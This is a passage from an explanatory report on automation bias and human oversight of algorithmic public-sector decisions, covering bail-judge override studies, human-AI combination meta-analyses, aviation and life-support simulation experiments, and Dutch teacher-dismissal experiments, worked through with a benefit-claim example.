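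More than half of the overrides must therefore be right for the official to improve on the machine's accuracy. When the machine is right nine times out of ten, the odds that it is wrong in a given case start at 1 to 9, so to justify an override the official needs a fact that is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the machine is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but an uneasy feeling about a claimant probably does not. A more accurate machine requires stronger evidence.

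### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether bail judges in a large city on the US East Coast improve on an algorithm when they depart from its advice. The law there directs judges to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The algorithm scores defendants on factors such as age and criminal record and recommends release or detention. Judges also receive information that the algorithm does not use, including a description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless, and sometimes a court officer's remarks about mental illness or a threat to a witness.

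The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release, 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, and 18 per cent of recommendations overall.

A judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, even if she is poor at predicting who will commit it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them (20 per cent) commit misconduct. The researchers would compare them with the 80 defendants to whom the algorithm gave the lowest scores. If 14 of those (17.5 per cent) would have committed misconduct, the judge's selection raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm's.

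The algorithm's 80 include people whom the judge detained, so nobody observed what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers could estimate from the pattern across judges how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released everyone below that score.

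On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

These figures rely heavily on the estimates for detained defendants. An analysis that ignored the random assignment could put the share of judges who did worse anywhere between 0 and 98 per cent, depending on its assumptions about those defendants. But several estimation methods and definitions of misconduct gave similar results, which makes the main finding fairly credible.

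The more and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones stressed mental health, drug use and financial resources. The less accurate judges also put too much weight on facts with little predictive value, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, although that case gave them no good reason to override the algorithm.

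The better judges show that the broken-leg argument can hold in practice. It would be hard for a court to let only those judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of them. Experience and demographic characteristics do not help much, because the better judges were similar to the others in both. But the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

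These judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The findings therefore apply to people who judge from a file, as Marta's caseworker does if she signs without phoning anyone, and do not measure what an official gains by asking. Bail judges also had to predict future behaviour and were permitted only one aim, while a housing claim depends on whether certain facts were true in September.

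Studies from other fields, as Angelova and colleagues summarise them, mostly suggest that overriding recommendations does not improve decisions. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees, and when doctors departed from a guideline for an irregular heartbeat, they usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. Algorithmic predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's context. Overrides have a better record in child welfare, notably in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

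The differences between judges are a problem for any benchmark based on human judgement. Two defendants with the same record could have quite different chances of a sound decision, depending on which judge was on duty. An authority that compares software with "an official" has to decide whether it means the average official, the best one or the one who handled the file.

### People and machines together

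In most offices, the realistic choice is between an official working alone and an official working with software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. They appeared in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, and their participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input.

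To combine tests with different scoring systems, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation,

with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that the combination scored half a standard deviation higher. The following table also includes results from an update that the same researchers published as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

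| Combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together typically did worse than the better of the two alone. The first row applies where the law requires an official to decide, and it supports giving her the software. Where the law allows a free choice, the second row matters more, and it gives little evidence that a person and a machine together do best.

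In the 2024 review, the outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did better than both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to distrust the AI.

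This is a problem for human oversight. If an authority buys software because it is more accurate than its staff, this evidence suggests that those staff are the least able to improve on it. They may still catch some serious mistakes, but an average score would not show this.

Results varied widely between experiments, and researchers may have chosen tasks that are unlike real work. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes in the 2024 review concerned choices from fixed options, where combinations did badly. For the fewer tasks that involved creating content, the estimate was positive but uncertain. Drafting a letter to Marta may therefore suit joint work better than deciding her claim, but none of this was tested in a benefit office.

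The 2026 update draws on 420 papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes include a score for AI alone, so the comparison in the second row uses a small part of the data. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding, reading and coding the papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and call this a sanity check.

The experiments may also have underestimated people. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback.

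In studies without feedback, human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.17), while in studies with feedback they did slightly better (*g* = 0.12). Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice. Combinations then did clearly worse without feedback (*g* = −0.31) and probably better with it (*g* = 0.30). No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may be responsible.

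If feedback does matter, many officials have little chance to learn from their mistakes. A caseworker who wrongly refuses Marta finds out only if she appeals, and one who wrongly pays someone may never find out. Years of experience in such an office can make caseworkers faster without making them more accurate.

### When officials' answers count as correct

All these comparisons require a correct answer to measure against. In bail cases, the researchers could use what released defendants later did, which is at least partly independent of the judge, although the record of it depends on whom the police arrest. Benefit files seldom include a comparable outcome, so the "correct" answer in a test is often an official's decision or a label someone assigned. In the Canadian child welfare study, one researcher labelled most of the notes alone.

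A machine can then lose marks for being right. Suppose that officials decide 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, and that a program decides 95 correctly, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. The program and the officials agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86,

or 86 per cent of cases. If the officials' decisions define the correct answer, the program's accuracy appears to be 86 per cent. A second program that imitates the officials perfectly, mistakes included, would score 100 per cent although it is right in only 90 per cent of cases. The test would rank the worse program first. It could also never show that a machine is better than the officials, because every departure from their decisions counts against it.

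The authority can avoid measuring officials' accuracy against their own judgements by checking a sample of decisions against facts that the original official did not supply, such as payroll data that arrived later. It can also plant known errors in test files. Where neither is possible, it can at least have two officials decide the same files separately. If they disagree on 15 of 100 yes-or-no cases, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 92.5 per cent. It may be lower, because both could be wrong in some of the other 85 cases.

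Replacing the human standard with another machine does not solve the problem. In the 2026 update, an AI agent from a different model family reviewed samples of the first agents' work and mostly agreed with them. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement does not establish accuracy and that different models may make similar errors. Similarly, two registers that copied from the same source will agree even if the source is wrong.

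Some questions have no answer independent of human judgement. Whether a student who comes home at weekends "actually lives" in the flat may depend on how one reads the rule, and a tribunal eventually decides which reading counts. Human judgement is the benchmark for such questions because the law authorises certain people to settle them, whether or not they do so consistently.

### Does the legal distinction hold up?

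European law largely distinguishes decisions by whether a person takes part in them. *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector (2023)* argues that legislation covers fully automated decisions but neglects those in which software only advises, although these affect many people through benefits administration and education. The risk that officials trust the software too much is especially high where they routinely make many similar decisions.

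Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), in *Automation Bias in Public Administration*, use this to object to the distinction itself. Legal systems give human decisions a special place because people are supposed to ensure fairness and quality. Officials who rely too heavily on a machine's proposals may fail to engage with the case or detect the machine's failures. Their involvement then no longer provides the safeguards that justified treating the decision differently. In the worst case, decisions could be worse with a support system than without one.

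The argument depends on how much officials defer to machine output, which varies between settings. The bail judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and their main error was in choosing which ones to override. SCHUFA has also made the legal boundary less rigid, since a score can count as a decision when its recipient relies on it strongly. A court then has to establish how strongly the recipient relied on the score, and it cannot tell this from a signature on the decision. Ruschemeier and Hondrich are right that the mere presence of a person is little evidence of fairness or quality.

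One reply is that a legal duty to use human judgement can be justified even if that judgement is no more accurate than a machine's. Courts hear defendants even when the evidence looks overwhelming and a hearing is unlikely to change the verdict. People may be entitled to have a person consider their case and answer for the result, even if this leads to some extra mistakes. How many extra mistakes are acceptable is a political question, and the answer may differ between issuing a parking permit and taking a child into care.

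This reply justifies a duty to judge, and an official who signs a file she has not read has not fulfilled that duty. Marta could complain about the unopened payslip even if the refusal was correct, although an English court may deny a remedy when the outcome would very probably have been the same. The reply does not help an authority that answers critics of its data by pointing to its officials. That authority is claiming that its staff catch the software's mistakes, and it needs figures on how often they do.

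## How automation bias arises and how it is measured

An authority can find out how often its staff catch the software's mistakes only by observing them on cases where the software is wrong. In ordinary work nobody knows which cases those are, so psychologists set a task with a known answer, make the machine fail at chosen moments, and compare people who use it with people who work without it. Researchers first did this in aviation. Their experiments explain why a caseworker might sign Marta Keller's refusal without opening the payslip, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

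### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, which appears to be the flight simulation described in Skitka's report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response.

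Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a test in which students responded to 100 events with or without a computer's help. The computer handled 88 events correctly, was silent on six, and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted on another six. Students with the computer missed about 41 per cent of the events on which it was silent, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. Students with the computer also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Only one of them resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

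The omission rate is the more reliable result because both groups faced the same events. The 65 per cent rate of following wrong instructions from the computer has no comparison group, since students without a computer received no such instructions.

On average, the students underestimated the computer's accuracy. It announced 94 per cent of events, and 94 per cent of its instructions were right, but they put both figures at about 82 per cent. Overestimating its accuracy therefore cannot explain why they followed it so often. Students who felt that the computer relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

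Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012 and called automation bias a "fairly robust and generic effect" across fields (reported in Kazim and Tomlinson). They also found that automated support often improves decisions overall. Their review came before any experiments in public administration, so it gives reason to expect that officials can show the bias, but no estimate of how often they do.

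### Shortcuts and withdrawn attention

The oldest explanation is that people save effort. Marta's caseworker can read "income above limit" instead of working out the answer from the file. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. She and her colleagues also compared the computer to a team member, because people tend to try less hard when they share a task.

People may follow wrong advice mainly because they don't look at the contrary evidence, or they may look at it and trust the machine more. To test this, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Across 18 versions of the story, the students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. With +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, the average was 0.01. Most students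 chose the more reliable source, which suggests that people weigh the evidence sensibly when they see it.

However, what people say they would do may not predict how they behave. Aviation Today reports that in a separate flight simulation, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The same pilots said afterwards that such a warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

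A second explanation is that people have too many tasks to attend to at once. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of people who monitor automated systems and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for their attention. People then neglect the system, which usually works, and turn to the tasks they still have to do themselves. A caseworker with a ringing telephone and a queue at the counter can most easily save time on the income check, because the software has already done it.

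Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, observed this process more directly. Engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which ones each student had checked.

When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students in the first experiment followed it. Seven of them had skipped necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading needed to discover the mistake. The students who followed the aid had spent no longer on each reading than usual, while those who noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis had slowed down. In a group without an aid, 93 per cent diagnosed the same fault correctly.

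In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- six had not checked everything they needed to;
- four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly;
- one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without a clear reason.

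Three of the four who misreported the readings remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the display had shown a much lower one. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found something similar with airline pilots, who tended to "remember" expected signals that had not been there.

Eleven students are too few to establish how common each route is, but it matters for human oversight that four of them looked at the readings without taking them in. An authority's log might show that the caseworker had Marta's payslip open for three seconds, but the caseworker could still have missed that the figure on it was 1,100 euros.

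### Trust and the effort of checking

People also adjust their checking to their experience of a system. In the second life-support experiment, half the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, trust fell sharply after an early failure and recovered slowly as correct diagnoses followed. Those students' checking stayed almost complete even after their trust had partly recovered, so a questionnaire about trust may not show what people check.

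Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which every correct diagnosis raises trust and lowers effort, which brings a further reward. Their data support the effect of failures better than the effect of successes, because students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses did not follow the wrong one more often than students who had seen five. But two hours may be too short to show an effect that could build up over years at a desk. In a benefit office, undetected mistakes could also raise trust. If the caseworker signs a wrong refusal and Marta does not appeal, the caseworker will remember it as another case in which the software was right.

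Kazim and Tomlinson describe experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people first trusted an automated aid, then distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

Lyell and Coiera concluded in a 2017 review that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, particularly if the machine's output is complicated to verify. Parasuraman and Manzey had emphasised competing tasks. In the first life-support experiment, students checked nearly everything when a few readings were enough to verify the aid's output. They checked less when they had to intervene in the system and watch how it reacted, above all if the aid would also carry out the repair. Marta's caseworker can easily compare a payslip with the income limit, but has to make phone calls or a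 visit to find out who sleeps in the flat.

Automation bias can also occur in easy tasks. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that in the simpler scenarios, wrong computer advice raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice. Related work by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggests that both too little and too much mental effort may increase the bias.

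Language models could make automation bias worse, because a fluent summary looks finished and gives the reader no obvious place to start checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct test of whether generative models produce more automation bias than earlier software.

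### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues classify automation bias by whether the person considered the contrary evidence. In *weak automation bias*, someone follows the machine's output, or the absence of one, without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In *strong automation bias*, someone has considered that evidence and still follows the machine. Marta's caseworker would show weak bias by signing the refusal without opening the payslip, and strong bias by reading that Marta earned 1,100 euros in September and still signing in the belief that the computer must be right.

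People deserve different kinds of blame for weak and strong bias. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as negligence, and strong bias as deference in which people surrender their own judgement. The students who opened the readings without taking them in do not fit easily into either category.

Evidence counts as within reach only if a person with the right training could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. Under this definition, mistakes caused by an impossible workload are not automation bias. That is fair to the caseworker, but it could exclude many of the mistakes an authority most needs to count, because Marta receives the same wrong refusal whether the caseworker was careless or had three minutes for the file.

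Examples of strong bias are harder to establish. Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own estimate for the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. The researchers counted those 38 cases, about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, as automation bias. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent.

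These experts may have deferred for good reason. An expert who is unsure can sensibly adopt the estimate of an AI with a good record, even if the decision turns out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system deserves, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who hesitantly judges a self-employed applicant creditworthy. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk, and the officer defers to it because it is usually accurate, although he knows its data included few people with irregular incomes.

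The loan officer seems biased, because he ignores a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. It is less clear whether the pathologists are. Their willingness to defer produced 38 bad outcomes but also 29 good ones, which are left out if only the bad ones are counted as bias. If each change had been equally likely to help or to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The experiment shows that experts give up correct judgements for wrong advice, but it is weak evidence that they would have done better by never changing their minds.

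### When checking does not pay

An official can also defer to a tool without misplaced trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour reliably but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors may fear being seen as overprescribers if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from prescription drugs. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such deference as automation bias, since it comes from the institution's incentives.

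A simple model shows how this can happen. An official who cares only about the consequences for herself gains by checking a recommendation if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, *L* her own loss if the mistake stands, and *c* the cost of checking.

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from any office. Suppose that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, that a check finds 60 per cent of the mistakes, that an undetected mistake costs the official 60 euros in rework and embarrassment, and that a check costs 10 euros in time. The expected benefit of checking is

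0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.80 euros,

so she does not check. A wrong refusal might cost the citizen 1,000 euros. If that loss counted instead of the official's own, the benefit would be 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 euros, and she should check every file.

If her own loss is 60 euros, the official would check only if more than about 28 per cent of recommendations were wrong. The more accurate the software, the less reason she has to check. Once it is accurate enough, skipping the check is also right for the citizens. If only 1 recommendation in 200 were wrong, their expected benefit from a check would be 3 euros, which is less than the check costs. Where *d* is zero, as for the Michigan staff who had only quarterly wage totals, no penalty can make reading the file worthwhile.

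The model leaves out the risk an official takes when she overrides a recommendation. She may have to explain herself if the recommendation was correct, whereas she can blame the software if she follows one that is wrong. Harsher penalties for mistakes could therefore make her more reluctant to override.

Evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in staff selection, reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias in flight simulations. However, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been careful people.

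### What the studies compare

Researchers measure reliance on machines in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice against no advice | How many extra mistakes the advice causes | Whether a person's advice would cause as many |
| Machine's advice against the same advice from a person | Whether people give extra weight to a machine | Whether they rely too much on both |
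| Agreement between decisions and recommendations | How often the two match | Whether the matching decisions are right, and whether the advice caused them |

Suppose that 200 caseworkers decide a file like Marta's, and a randomly chosen half see the software's wrong proposal to refuse the claim. Of the 100 who see it, 40 refuse. Of the 100 who see no proposal, 15 refuse because they overlook or misread the payslip. The proposal therefore caused about 25 of the 40 wrong refusals in the first group. Without the second group, a researcher might have attributed all 40 to the proposal.

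Data from everyday work often lack a comparison group of people working without the automated aid. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Some of those clinicians might have misread the trace without the computer.

The difference between people's accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong, a difference of about 60 points. For very experienced radiologists the figures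 were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right ones raised it by about 20. The size of the effect may also depend on the experiment's design, since the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

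Researchers can test whether people give advice more weight because it comes from a machine by keeping the advice the same and changing only its supposed source. In the example of the 200 caseworkers, a third group of 100 might see the same refusal under a colleague's name. If 40 of them also refuse, people trust the machine no more than the colleague. The advice still causes 25 wrong refusals, which harm claimants whatever its supposed source.

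In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, reported by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants studied a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that person in a game. Some received no advice, while others received advice labelled as coming from an AI or an expert. Among participants who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent did when the AI advised it. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect, so the AI label seems to have made the advice more persuasive, at least in this game. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic and human advice in decisions about Dutch teachers' contracts and found no greater deference to the algorithm.

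Agreement rates are the easiest measure to obtain, because an authority can calculate them from its records, but they are the least informative about bias. Suppose two offices each decide 100 claims using software that is right in 95 of them. In the first office, officials correct the software's five mistakes and accept its other recommendations. In the second, they accept the five mistakes and reject five correct recommendations. Both offices agree with the software in 95 per cent of cases, but the second decides ten claims wrongly while the first decides them all correctly.

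A high rate of agreement between officials and software is not by itself evidence of automation bias, because officials who decided carefully without seeing the recommendations would also agree with accurate software most of the time. To detect bias, evaluators can independently establish which recommendations were wrong and count how many of those the officials followed.

### When advice helps on average

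Wrong advice can cause mistakes while the software still improves decisions overall. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *g* the gain in accuracy when it is right, and *h* the loss in accuracy when it is wrong, both measured against people without advice. The advice helps on average if

*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *h*, which is the same as *r* > *h* ÷ (*g* + *h*).

The averages in Skitka's report allow an estimate of this threshold for the flight simulation. The total for students without the computer implies that they scored full marks on the six events where the other students received a wrong instruction.

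| Events | Number | Average correct with computer | Average correct without computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Computer silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Computer's instruction wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

When the computer was right, it raised accuracy from 81.6 to 94.4 per cent, a gain of 12.7 points before rounding. When it was silent or wrong, accuracy fell from 98.6 to 47 per cent, a loss of 51.6 points. The threshold is

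51.6 ÷ (12.7 + 51.6) ≈ 80 per cent.

The computer was right on 88 of the 100 events, which explains why the students who used it did better overall. The abstract of the published article still reports first the advantage of the students who had no computer. That advantage was large on the events where the computer failed, but there were only 12 of these.

The threshold is rough because any response to a silent event counted as noticing it, whereas the 88 ordinary events required a correct response. The calculation also assumes that people would react the same way to a less reliable computer, although the life-support experiments suggest they would check it more often.

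It also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake caused by wrong advice does twice as much harm as a mistake prevented by right advice, the threshold rises to about 89 per cent, and the computer in the simulation falls just short of it.

Advice can also help on average but harm a particular group. Benefit software might be right for 95 per cent of claimants with steady earnings but only 60 per cent of those whose hours have recently changed, as Marta's have. If nine in ten claimants had steady earnings, the software would be right in 91.5 per cent of cases overall. If officials reacted to it as the students did, the 80 per cent threshold would apply, and the software would be well above it for claimants as a whole but well below it for people like Marta.

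## Experiments on reliance on machine advice

The 80 per cent threshold comes from research on students in a flight simulator, and officials may react to software differently. More recent experiments tested people whose work is closer to that of Marta Keller's caseworker, including Dutch civil servants, benefits advisers in Los Angeles, and bank and personnel staff in Germany and Italy. The results look contradictory, since the advisers often followed wrong suggestions, even on questions that most of their colleagues answered correctly without help, while the bank and personnel staff mostly disregarded an algorithm's advice, although following it would have earned them more money.

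### The same score from an algorithm or from consultants

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good record who lost her job because of an algorithm's score. Each participant played a board member of a fictional Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. Dutch secondary school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens are realistic participants.

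A table on the screen showed a short written assessment of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would teach. The two always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed assessment and another teacher had the negative one. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

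| Study | Participants | Dropped the lowest-scoring teacher, score from algorithm | Dropped her, score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens followed advice from the algorithm about as often as advice from the consultants. Even with both groups of citizens combined, the odds of following the algorithm could have been from about 25% lower to about 50% higher than the odds of following the consultants, so the experiments could have missed a modest preference for the algorithm. The civil servants followed advice from the algorithm less often than advice from the consultants, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

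Between 77 and 89 per cent of each group dropped the teacher with the negative written assessment, whatever the source of the score. This is good evidence that people do not defer automatically, at least when the contrary evidence is in the next column. Participants could hardly overlook the assessment there, but a caseworker can easily leave a payslip unopened. The experiments could therefore detect strong automation bias but were badly suited to detecting weak bias. Each participant also made only one decision and had no previous experience with the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials might defer more after working with a reliable system for some time.

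It is also unclear which choice was correct. If the score was 95 per cent accurate, a participant who kept the teacher who scored 4 because of a few lines from a personnel officer may have made the worse decision. The experiments measured which source people followed, not how many mistakes they made.

A military experiment also found little difference in how people responded to machine and human advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than a comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI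 and human advice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may have taught the cadets to trust AI to the right degree. But the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely above chance. Someone who recognises the aircraft has less reason to take advice. The public also took part three years earlier than the cadets, in 2022.

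### Advice that fits a stereotype

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. Some participants saw the lowest-scoring teacher with a typical Dutch surname, and others saw her with the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 per cent dropped her when she had a Dutch name and 12.3 per cent when she had a Moroccan one.

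The researchers conclude that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. The result meets the usual standard of 5 in 100 only if the test includes just the differences in the expected direction, as the researchers had planned in advance. The difference also depends on who supplied the score.

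| Study and source of the score | Dropped her with a Dutch name | Dropped her with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Nearly all of the difference among citizens comes from those who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point, or about two people. The two gaps do not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that algorithms make people less selective. But it provides hardly any direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

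The design also allows another explanation. Because the teacher with the lowest score always had the Moroccan name, participants who were more willing to drop a Moroccan-Dutch teacher regardless of her score would have produced the same figures. To distinguish this from selective adherence, the researchers would have had to give the name to a high-scoring teacher as well, or withhold the scores from some participants.

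Among the 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, the pattern was reversed: 5.0 per cent dropped the teacher with the Moroccan name, compared with 8.3 per cent for the Dutch name. They answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm that used nationality helped select families for fraud checks. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms.

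They have some evidence for this. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison concerns distrust of algorithms, not the treatment of the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and 498 people are too few to establish that the distrust was absent.

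The civil servants may instead have wanted to make a good impression, since they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this possibility but consider it less plausible. Fair treatment alone would have produced equal rates for both names, so some civil servants seem to have shown the opposite bias. Either the scandal or a wish to appear unprejudiced could explain this, and the scandal would probably have strengthened that wish. The citizens and the civil servants differed in occupation, average age (47 and 55) and date of participation, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the scandal.

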